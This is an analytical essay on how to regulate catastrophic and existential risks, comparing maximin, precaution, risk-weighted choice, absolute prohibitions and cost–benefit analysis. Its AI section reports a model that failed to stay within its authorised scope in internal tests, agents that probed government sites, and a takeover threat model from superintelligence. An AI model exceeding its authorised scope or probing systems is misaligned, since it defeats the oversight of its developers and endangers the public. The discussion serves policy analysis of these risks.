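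In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off, but he allows four exceptions. In two, the worst outcome is so probable or so bad that ordinary cost–benefit analysis might already justify eliminating it. In another, the probability distribution has a "fat tail", so extreme outcomes are likelier than one would expect. The remaining exception is deep uncertainty. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Sunstein (2021) argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst outcome is too disastrous to contemplate.

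The argument for maximin is most persuasive when the precaution is cheap. Officials cannot calculate an expected value without probabilities, so maximin is sensible if one mistake would waste some money and the opposite mistake would lose everything. It is much less persuasive when the precaution is expensive, creates its own dangers, or gives up what Sunstein calls "miracles", meaning technologies with a small or unknown chance of an extraordinary benefit. A regulator who cannot assign a probability to either the disaster or the miracle has no evidence that the disaster is more likely. Choosing to avoid the disaster is therefore a moral judgement that losing what people already have is worse than missing out on a possible benefit.

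Even rough knowledge of the stakes can make maximin unnecessary. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt it, even though they cannot say where in that range the benefits will fall. The same method, called breakeven analysis, can show that banning a technology would be a mistake, as when the technology costs society $500 million and its benefits are at least $600 million. The method fails when the ranges overlap, such as when both costs and benefits could be anywhere from zero to $900 billion.

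Some theorists would treat all the unknown outcomes as equally likely. Sunstein considers this arbitrary. If the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets a probability of one half. Dividing catastrophe into plague and war then raises its total probability to two-thirds without any new evidence.

### Paying to keep options open

Irreversible harm is a reason for caution that does not depend on maximin. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The idea comes from finance, where investors pay for the right to decide after they have learned more.

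Suppose a government can release a gene-edited mosquito now or test it on an island for a year. There is an 80% chance that the mosquito is harmless and will bring benefits of 100, and a 20% chance that it will wreck the food chain, a harm of 300. Nobody can recall it after a full release. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. The trial would reveal whether the mosquito is harmless, but the delay would reduce the benefits from 100 to 90. The government would then release it only if it is harmless, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72.

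Now suppose that officials could recall a harmful mosquito after it had done damage worth only 10. Releasing it at once would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78, and the trial would no longer be worthwhile, entirely because officials could undo the mistake. Someone who cares only about expected value should therefore be willing to give up some benefit to keep a decision reversible.

The calculation is harder when the probabilities are unknown. Until 2023, Circular A-4, the White House's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations, allowed agencies to defer a decision while they collected data, but warned that delay also has costs. Sunstein points out that an agency with too little information to decide will usually have too little to calculate the costs of waiting. During the coronavirus pandemic, waiting for better data could lead to many deaths.

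Keeping options open justifies a pause only if people will learn something from it. If the government postponed the mosquito's release for ten years without running a trial, it would lose the benefits during that time and know no more about the mosquito. Delay can also do irreversible harm, because children may die of malaria during a trial. And a permanent ban would remove the flexibility that the argument is meant to protect.

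### Danger on both sides

A strong precautionary principle can forbid both acting and not acting. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives over ten years. Experts think there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger, in which case the drug could harm millions. Maximin requires a regulator to reject the drug. But if any possible harm to health calls for precaution, the regulator must not reject it either, because thousands of people might then die of heart disease.

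The same problem arises with catastrophes. Research on new pathogens might cause a pandemic or provide the tools to stop one. Missile defence might make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke an arms race that leads to one. AI might destroy humanity or cure its worst diseases. A weak principle avoids the contradiction by leaving the decision open, so it gives little support to anyone who wants to restrict these technologies.

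Some people have used the precautionary principle to argue for risky technology rather than against it. They reason that human survival is precarious, especially now that so many people live in crowded cities where a lethal disease could spread quickly. If humanity can adapt to such threats in time only by developing new biotechnology, then failing to develop it could be catastrophic. Precaution might then require even germ-line engineering, which changes the genes that people pass on to their children. This argument depends mostly on the assumption that nothing else would work in time. If vaccines and better ventilation could stop the disease, precaution would not require anyone to alter human embryos. Still, a list of possible catastrophes should include those that could result from lacking a technology.

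If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify precaution, people can also invent catastrophes to suit either side. One person might fear that tiny self-copying machines will consume all life on Earth, and another might reply that only such machines could defeat an alien plague. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) compares the case for attending to existential risks with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should worship God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs the burden of worship. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who defends research on existential risk, had rejected the comparison, arguing that the wager supports no particular action because rival religions give incompatible advice. Munthe answers that the existential-risk argument has the same defect because people can imagine so many ways for nature or technology to destroy humanity.

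Häggström also argued that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for hell, much as Gardiner limits his principle to realistic threats. Munthe considers any such threshold arbitrary, and adds that dismissing a danger because it is uncertain conflicts with the main reason for worrying about existential risk, the scale of the possible harm. Phillips-Robins thinks a sensible threshold would have to vary. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not. But a regulator with the figures needed to set such thresholds could use them in a cost–benefit analysis instead.

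Munthe is too quick to treat all imagined dangers alike. Astronomers have watched a comet hit Jupiter, and pathogens have escaped from laboratories, so we can take asteroids and laboratory leaks more seriously than an alien plague without setting an exact threshold. But this kind of evidence rules out only the fanciful cases, and for AI and pathogen research there are credible mechanisms on both sides.

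Maximin also fails when no option removes the worst outcome. Phillips-Robins describes an official who wants to prevent a pandemic. Several policies would make one less likely, but the worst pandemic remains possible under all of them, so maximin gives no guidance. Bostrom draws the stranger conclusion that, since humanity might go extinct whatever anyone does, following maximin would mean doing whatever is best if extinction is near, and so partying as if there were no tomorrow.

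An obvious fix is to choose the option that makes the worst outcome least likely. People then only need to rank the probabilities, which they can sometimes do without estimating them numerically. But if the worst outcome is existential catastrophe, this rule is the same as maxipok.

### The price of precaution

Munthe uses "the price of precaution" for everything people give up to be careful, including the cost of investigating a danger, any new risks the investigation creates, and the benefits they forgo while they wait. For an existential risk, this price seems to have no limit, because the harm would be so great that another study always looks worthwhile, however much a government has spent on earlier ones. Munthe calls this the black hole challenge because the danger seems to draw in the resources for everything else, including clean drinking water and the fight against antibiotic resistance.

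Munthe suggests two ways to set a limit. The first is to identify an option that is "good enough". Suppose the choices range from using a technology at once to never using it, with longer and longer investigations in between. If a moderate investigation would be good enough, a shorter one is irresponsible and a longer one is hard to justify. The standard depends on what people already have. A patient whose disease has no treatment should accept more uncertainty about a new drug than a patient who already has a decent one. A society whose members live to 300 has little reason to gamble on living to 400. He admits that nobody has worked out what makes an option good enough.

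Munthe's second suggestion, which he finds slightly more promising, is to fix the stopping point in advance. People are reluctant to begin a vague and endless project, and once they have begun, they tend to find reasons to continue. A government might therefore give a panel three years and a fixed budget to study a new crop bacterium, then decide on whatever evidence it has. Munthe accepts that the limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would at least protect other programmes. However, it would be hard to defend if the panel discovered something alarming in its last month.

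*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, measures some of the harm from precaution in one case. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose by different amounts because some regions had depended more on nuclear power than others. The paper uses these differences to estimate how higher prices affected electricity use and, in turn, deaths in cold weather.

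They estimated that the higher prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014, presumably because people heated their homes less. The cities contain only 28% of Japan's population, so the national toll was probably higher. By one estimate, the evacuation around the plant caused 1,232 deaths.

The 1,280 deaths attributed to electricity prices are a statistical estimate. Public campaigns to save power may also have persuaded people to turn down their heating, and that effect is hard to separate from the effect of prices. The comparison with the evacuation also does not prove that the shutdown was a mistake. The shutdown could only help by preventing another accident, so the deaths in cold homes should be weighed against the chance that it did. A full account would also include air pollution from the extra fossil fuel, which counts against the shutdown.

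### Cost–benefit analysis with written reasons

Phillips-Robins would rather have American agencies quantify such costs than follow a precautionary principle. He proposed amending Circular A-4 so that agencies would apply ordinary cost–benefit analysis to catastrophic and existential risks. They would also send the White House an annual report with experts' estimates of the risks in their field. When an analysis relied on a tiny chance of an enormous loss or gain, the agency would have to explain in writing why the policy made sense apart from the numbers.

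One reason for requiring the explanation is that fat tails make estimates of extreme outcomes unreliable. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a 90% chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by two to five degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. If the odds follow a bell curve, warming of more than about six degrees is very unlikely, but if the curve has a fat tail, there is more than a 1% chance of warming above ten degrees. The available evidence is not enough to tell which curve is right. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that on some assumptions the expected loss is infinite. Phillips-Robins concludes that officials should treat the results as suggestive.

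His other reason is the problem of fanaticism. A claim that a programme will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake. On some models of how people should update their beliefs, the expected value of a programme falls as its promoters claim a bigger payoff, because the claim loses credibility faster than the payoff grows. Doubts about the analysis make an extravagant estimate of benefits look too high here, whereas Ord and colleagues used similar doubts to argue that a reassuring estimate of risk was too low.

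A written explanation could expose a policy justified only by multiplying an enormous number by a guess. But an articulate official can find plausible reasons for almost any policy, and may give more weight to a danger that makes a good story than to an equally serious one that doesn't. The proposal's main advantage is that it includes a technology's benefits in the analysis from the start, so an agency that wanted to ban the heart drug would have to count the patients the drug might have saved.

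Cost–benefit analysis needs probabilities, so Phillips-Robins also argues against the idea of deep uncertainty. He follows the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that people act as if they assigned a probability to every event. New Yorkers may say that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they still take the train to work, which they would not do if they thought an attack was likely.

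A related argument, the Dutch book, concerns bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. They will spend $1.20 and get back $1. A person can be sure of avoiding such losses only if their betting odds obey the rules of probability. A sensible person might refuse to bet, but Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers cannot refuse, because doing nothing about climate change is also a choice, and society will be worse off if it is the wrong one.

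Defenders of deep uncertainty agree that people have to choose, but deny that choosing proves they have a meaningful probability in mind. Keynes observed that the need to act makes people behave as if they had done a proper calculation, and he distrusted the methods they use. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule object that one can extract a number from almost anyone without giving it "any credible epistemic warrant". A choice also reveals less than Friedman's argument suggests, since a commuter would board the train whether she thought the chance of an attack was one in a million or one in a billion.

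A regulator sometimes needs only a rough range. The judge Richard Posner put the minimum cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. On that figure, banning a technology that would bring $100 billion in benefits is worthwhile only if the ban lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 6,000. An official who is confident that the reduction is well above or below that threshold can decide without knowing it exactly. If serious experts' estimates of the reduction range from one in a billion to one in ten, the official cannot decide this way, and averaging the estimates would hide the disagreement.

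Phillips-Robins answers that intuitive rules such as the precautionary principle suffer from the same biases as numerical guesses, so officials should try to improve their guesses. This is a good reason to publish the calculation, because critics can then dispute the one in 6,000 or the $600 trillion, although it does not show that every guess contains useful information.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

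Buchak proposes a middle way between expected value and maximin. She argues that two reasonable people can agree on how good and how likely every outcome is, yet choose differently, because one cares more about avoiding the worst outcome and the other about having a chance of the best.

Suppose a gamble pays 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 200, while a safe option pays 50. The gamble's expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, so someone who maximizes expected value takes it. Starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvement, weighted by its probability, gives the same answer. The improvement from −200 to 100 is 300, and −200 + 0.9 × 300 = 70.

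Buchak allows a cautious person to give the improvement less weight than its probability, for example by squaring it. Since 0.9 squared is 0.81, the gamble is then worth

−200 + 0.81 × 300 = 43,

which is less than 50, so caution wins. If the prize rises from 100 to 120, the improvement is 320 and the gamble is worth −200 + 0.81 × 320 = 59.2, so the cautious person accepts it. Maximin would refuse however large the prize became, because the gamble's worst outcome would still be −200. Buchak considers maximin unreasonable for this reason.

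Buchak applies the method to climate policy. In her example, unrestricted industry carries a 5% chance of drastic warming, which is worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise gives them 500. Limiting emissions reduces the chance of drastic warming to 1% but otherwise gives them nothing. Unrestricted industry has an expected value of −25 and the limits have one of −100, so an expected-value maximiser would choose industry. Buchak's cautious person raises the probability of the better outcome to the power of 2.5, which means caring nearly five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. The values are then about −764 for industry and −248 for the limits, so this person would choose the limits.

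Because nobody can ask future people how much risk they would accept, Buchak argues that governments should assume they are this cautious. She compares this to a carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to take them anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. She admits that she cannot fully explain why taking a risk for someone else requires more justification than passing up a benefit for them. Without that asymmetry, future people could equally complain that their ancestors had been too timid and left them poorer.

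Present people in the example prefer unrestricted industry, by 435 units if they follow expected value. The cautious future people prefer limits on industry by about 516 units. Buchak thinks the future people's preference should prevail because they are at least as numerous and have more at stake. On these figures, the difference between the two groups' stakes is small unless future people outnumber present people. She leaves open what to do when a policy might bring wonderful results for people now alive and terrible ones for their descendants, as many people think advanced AI might.

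The method also requires probabilities. For cases without them, Farber's *Uncertainty* (2012) proposes an "α-precautionary principle", based on a rule from economics that scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. α is the weight on the worst outcome, so the rule is maximin when α is 1. In the original gamble, a person would give up the safe 50 only if α were below one-sixth. Farber would be very cautious about climate change and less so about nanotechnology. His rule lets a large benefit count even when nobody knows its probability, but somebody still has to choose α, and the rule ignores every outcome between the extremes.

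Buchak's argument fits climate change better than extinction. It rests on what future people could reasonably complain about, and extinction would leave no future people to complain. People alive today could still object to a risk of extinction, but whoever takes the risk can ask many of them what they think.

Her theory also explains why caution matters less for most inventions than for existential risks. If a society takes the original gamble 100 times and the results are independent, the average payoff has only about a 2% chance of falling below the safe 50. Even a cautious society should therefore accept many separate risks, such as approving new drugs, when the odds are good. Later successes could not make up for extinction, because it would end the series of gambles. Some writers would therefore forbid risking it at all.

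## The rule that some outcomes must never be risked

An absolute prohibition forbids risking a given outcome, whatever benefit the risk might bring. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known version in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He wrote that nobody may ever make "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" a stake in "the hazards of action". His rule would forbid using a new source of energy that would end poverty but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

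### Jonas's reasons

Jonas (1972) argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that older moral rules suited people whose actions had short-range effects. Commands such as "love thy neighbour" concern people who live at the same time and can meet. Farming and fishing could not exhaust the land or the sea, so nobody had to think about the survival of nature or of humanity. If a well-meant act did harm much later, nobody blamed the person who did it.

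Modern technology changed this because its effects spread around the world, accumulate, and are often irreversible. People's power to act has also outgrown their ability to foresee the results. A chemist might invent a compound in a year, but its effects on the oceans might take a century to appear. Jonas concluded that ignorance of the final consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

Jonas's other reason is that no one may wager everything other people have. He accepted that people cannot act without putting others at some small risk, as everyone who drives a car does. But the human future belongs partly to people who are not yet born, and they cannot refuse the bet or vote against the politicians who make it. "The non-existent has no lobby," he wrote. He did allow a statesman to stake a nation's existence to save it from a terrible evil, though not to win it some greater good. That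 exception did not cover most new technology, which he thought offered improvement rather than rescue.

Since forecasts about technology often conflict, Jonas advised people to give more weight to the worse one. He called his wider method a "heuristics of fear", in which people imagine a disaster to discover what they would hate to lose. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains that, in Jonas's view, people have to cultivate this fear because they will not share the fate of distant generations. Giving the worse forecast more weight makes sense when two forecasts are about equally credible and only the bad outcome is permanent. But Jonas thought the mere possibility of disaster was enough to justify it, so his advice is as open to invented catastrophes as a strong precautionary principle is.

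Jonas admitted that someone can sacrifice the future for a good present without contradicting themselves. He based the rule not on logic but on a theory of nature in which living things have purposes, and a world with purposes is better than one without them. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, doubts that Jonas established this theory by reason alone. Dinneen points to an endnote in which Jonas concedes that his argument exploits a preference people already have. The rule is also stricter than most people would expect. Jonas held that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness, which a utilitarian would deny.

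The word "essence" extends the rule beyond extinction. Jonas worried about drugs that control behaviour, about redesigning human genes, and about treatments that stop ageing. If people no longer died, they would have to stop having children, and the world would lose the curiosity of those who see it for the first time. He posed this as an open question. Bostrom, by contrast, counts control over human biology among the abilities of a mature civilisation. A therapy that Jonas might forbid as a threat to human nature could therefore be part of the potential Bostrom wants to protect.

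### How the rule differs from maxipok and precaution

Suppose there is a 1% chance this century that a plague will kill everyone. A laboratory could develop a vaccine that would halve the danger, but the research has a 0.1% chance of releasing a pathogen that kills everyone. With the research, the total risk is 0.1% + 99.9% × 0.5%, or about 0.6%. Under maxipok, the research should go ahead because 0.6% is less than 1%. Jonas's rule, read literally, forbids it because the laboratory would stake humanity's existence.

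If the same research were expected to yield a cure for malaria but no protection against the plague, both rules would forbid it, because under neither rule can the cure make up for the added risk. The two rules lead to different decisions mainly when taking one existential risk would reduce another.

A precautionary principle would start from the evidence that the laboratory might leak. Bertrand explains that governments following such a principle take provisional measures and adjust them as scientists learn more, so they might relax the rules if new evidence suggested the laboratory was safe. Jonas thought that uncertainty about powerful technology would never disappear, and the duty he described does not lapse as evidence comes in.

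### Repeated small risks of ruin

People who reject Jonas's theory of nature may still have reasons for an absolute prohibition. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) offers two, both based on the idea of ruin in gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses all his money, unlike one who loses half, can't keep playing to win it back.

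One reason for this rule is that nobody can learn from extinction by trial and error. Engineers make aircraft safer by investigating crashes, and a town can build higher walls after a flood. But a society that prepares only after disasters will not survive a danger whose first disaster kills everyone. Taleb and colleagues add that past survival is weak evidence of safety, since surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

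This is a good argument for investigating dangers in advance. It is weaker as an argument for prohibition, because people can often learn from models, small experiments and near misses. For example, biologists can learn something about a laboratory leak that might infect everyone by studying one that infects three people. The argument also does not establish how much risk is too much.

The other reason is that small risks add up. If an act has a probability p of causing ruin, and people repeat it n times with independent results, the chance of ruin at some point is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a risk of one in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

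| Number of acts | Chance of ruin at some point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Each act may look reasonable by itself, but the same reasons will apply to the next one. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat total ruin as if it were inevitable whenever there is a genuine risk of it.

That conclusion holds only if the risk stays high for as long as people keep taking it. If the first risk were one in 10,000 and each later risk were half the one before, the total would never exceed two in 10,000. People who believe in a time of perils hope that the risk will fall in something like this way.

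The results also have to be independent. Suppose physicists think that a certain kind of collision would destroy the Earth either every time or never, and that there is a one-in-10,000 chance that it would. A thousand collisions are then no more dangerous than one, because if the first is harmless, the rest will be too. The formula is better suited to laboratory accidents or false alarms of nuclear attack, where each outcome depends partly on chance.

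Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. It is doubtful that the loss is infinite, since the Earth will not stay habitable forever and even Bostrom's largest estimates of how much life the future could hold are finite. The argument also implies, implausibly, that a 1% chance of ruin is as bad as a 99% chance.

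They limit their prohibition to harm that could spread through the whole world. They argue that it doesn't cover small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would do local damage of a kind that experts have studied. They also exclude vaccination. The prohibition does cover genetically modified crops, because these can breed with wild plants and nobody can then separate the two. They compare supporters' claim that the crops could prevent famine to telling people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and farm policies, which governments could change without taking the risk.

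A prohibition with these limits would leave room for much innovation. As the paper points out, people have made progress largely by tinkering, learning from failures that each do limited harm. But the case against modified crops doesn't justify the step from worldwide effects to ruin. Almost 90% of American corn was genetically modified in 2014, so a mistake could affect a great many people, but that does not show that it could kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki's demand for separate evidence that survivors could not recover is as reasonable for crops as for AI.

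### A threshold has to cover the total

Like a strong precautionary principle, a ban on every risk of extinction would forbid both acting and not acting, since either may carry some remote risk. Taleb and colleagues answer a related complaint, that by their reasoning nobody should cross the road. They reply that people look before crossing and that one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else.

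This is a fair answer about roads, but some acts have a remote chance of harming everybody. The paper treats some of these risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. It also says that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10<sup>−40</sup> to 10<sup>−30</sup> would not be very worrying. In effect, it accepts a threshold below which a risk of ruin is tolerable, but if ruin were infinitely bad, even a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup> would be too high.

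A threshold makes the rule usable, but a limit on each act is not enough. If a government allows any act with a risk of up to one in 10,000, it could approve a thousand such acts and reach the 9.5% chance of disaster shown in the table. A company could also divide one dangerous project into a hundred stages and keep each stage under the limit.

Suppose instead that society allows a total risk of 0.1% per century, and that three technologies compete for the allowance.

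| Technology | Benefit | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.08% |
| B | 60 | 0.04% |
| C | 50 | 0.05% |

Technology A has the largest benefit, but adding either of the others would exceed the limit. B and C together bring a benefit of 110 at a risk of about 0.09%, so they are the better choice. Making this choice requires estimating the benefits, so a limit on total risk still needs cost–benefit analysis. Governments would also have to agree on how to share the allowance. A risk of 0.1% per century still accumulates to 63% over a thousand centuries, so anyone persuaded by the argument from ruin would want the allowance to shrink over time.

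### When the forbidden act would make humanity safer

In the plague example, a strict ban leaves humanity with a 1% risk instead of 0.6%. A defender of the ban might say the laboratory would be to blame for a disaster it caused but not for one it failed to prevent. Most people accept some distinction of this kind. They think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. But the surgeon sacrifices one person for others, whereas the vaccine research gives the same people it puts at risk a better chance of survival.

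Jonas's allowance for the statesman suggests amending the rule so that nobody may risk humanity's existence except to reduce a greater threat to it. The amended rule permits the vaccine research and forbids the malaria research, as maxipok does.

Taleb and colleagues give a practical reason to resist such exceptions. They think people who intervene to prevent one disaster often create another, like a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to remove a harmless growth. They would rather remove the source of a danger or put barriers in its way. In the plague example, this might mean closing laboratories that work on the most dangerous pathogens.

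Their warning is a good reason to distrust the 0.1% figure, especially if it comes from the laboratory. If the true chance of a disastrous leak were 0.6%, the research would raise the total risk to about 1.1%. But people cannot remove the source of some dangers, such as asteroids, and a strict ban could forbid any method of deflecting an asteroid that had some chance of causing a catastrophe itself.

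### The fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the air

Physicists faced a possible risk of this kind in 1942, when about eight of them met in Berkeley and Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. The bomb's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei and release energy, which would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

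Hans Bethe calculated that a reaction igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski later studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said that he never thought of this possibility during the test and worried instead that a component he had helped design would fail.

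Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the physics in a 1946 report, though it may not follow the wartime reasoning exactly. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's main finding that heated air would always lose more energy through radiation than the reactions could supply. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very easily. The safety margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could produce them. The three physicists still called for further work, because the argument was complex and the experiments behind it were unsatisfactory.

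Compton is supposed to have set a numerical limit on the risk. The story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959. According to Horgan's account of her article, Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds of disaster were slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus gives the limit as three in a million, about nine times as high, and describes it as a condition for going ahead. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which sounds more like an absolute prohibition than a threshold.

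In the 1970s, Bethe responded that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance whatever of igniting the atmosphere. The 1946 report does not support either number, because it compares energy gained with energy lost and never estimates a probability. There is good evidence that physicists took the fear seriously in 1942 and worked to settle it, but the only evidence that anyone set a threshold before the test is a magazine interview from fourteen years later.

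If Compton did accept a risk of three in a million, he accepted about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of roughly 2.3 billion people, seven times the limit in the collider example.

Whether a strict prohibition would have stopped the test depends on how certain the physicists had to be. After the war, according to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee that atomic bombs were "extremely unlikely" to ignite the air or the sea, which falls short of certainty. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, feared a similar catastrophe from an underwater test in 1946. He admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics, but wrote that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider.

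Whether air can sustain the reaction is a fixed physical fact. Bridgman's caution would be reasonable if the outcome instead varied by chance from one explosion to the next. Two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory concluded in 1979 that no explosion could make the atmosphere or the oceans burn in this way. An absolute prohibition is much easier to follow when scientists can show that the feared disaster is impossible, because they then don't have to decide how small a chance is acceptable.

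### Prohibitions and stopping thresholds for AI

Nobody has made a comparable calculation for advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems but cannot choose exactly what goals the systems end up with. They say a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would take the resources people need to live, and people could not stop it. Everyone would die, so developers would have no chance to correct the mistake.

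Their proposed treaty would put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, perhaps any group of more than eight of the best chips available in 2024. It would also outlaw research into more powerful methods, and governments would have to be ready to stop violators by force. In a 2023 essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

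The proposal does not depend on a rule that extinction must never be risked. Yudkowsky and Soares think that extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and at those odds almost any decision rule supports a ban. The proposal also accepts some risk of nuclear war to prevent a likelier disaster, a trade that Jonas's rule, read literally, would not allow. Their main disagreement with critics is therefore about probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% would need a much stricter rule to reach the same policy. That person would also have to consider the people who may die waiting for cures that advanced AI could find, a point Bostrom stressed in a 2026 reply to calls for a ban.

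Other campaigners want to forbid particular uses and abilities. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its examples include giving AI systems control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission. Limits like these are easier to enforce than a limit on probability. An inspector could check whether a machine is authorised to launch a missile, but could not measure whether a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of ending civilisation. However, a list covers only the dangers people have already thought of.

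The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The safety condition resembles the near-certainty that Taleb and colleagues demand. The prohibition would postpone the benefits rather than give them up for good, but the delay could be very long, because scientists may find it hard to agree about the safety of a system that nobody is allowed to build.

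Some AI companies have set thresholds for themselves. These usually describe an ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has that ability. In its original policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

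The best argument for the change resembles the argument for the vaccine research. If a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the total risk may rise. But every company can consider itself the careful one, and then none will stop. Rules that applied to all of them would remove this excuse, which is a good reason for governments to set the thresholds.

OpenAI has treated its thresholds as reasons to add safeguards, though it has sometimes stopped altogether. On 1 September 2026 it said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level in its framework, for cyberattacks. It began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

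Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Withholding a model protects the public from some dangers, but the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares fear could begin inside the company before any release.

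To guard against that, a developer has to stop training. OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). The company therefore decides for itself when the risk is low enough, although Jonas would say that what it is risking does not belong to it.

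## Economic models that trade growth against extinction risk

Governments put a price on small risks of death whenever they decide whether a road needs a crash barrier or a factory needs a filter. Economists have applied the same method to global catastrophes. Some have built models in which a society can accept a chance of extinction in return for faster growth, a trade that an absolute prohibition on extinction risk would rule out.

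### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average, and economists call that amount the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, which is very different from what someone would pay to avoid certain death.

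Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Analysts also discount later costs and benefits, partly because money invested now would grow and partly because people prefer good things sooner. At 7% a year, a $100 benefit in ten years counts as $51 today, and the same benefit in a century counts as 12 cents. Discounting at such rates moderately affects plans for the next decade but gives the distant future almost no weight.

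### Preventing catastrophe for the sake of people now alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They argue that the United States should spend far more on prevention even if future generations do not matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than most researchers use.

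Most of the risk estimates come from Toby Ord, who puts the chance over the next century at 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one, or about 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. This is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

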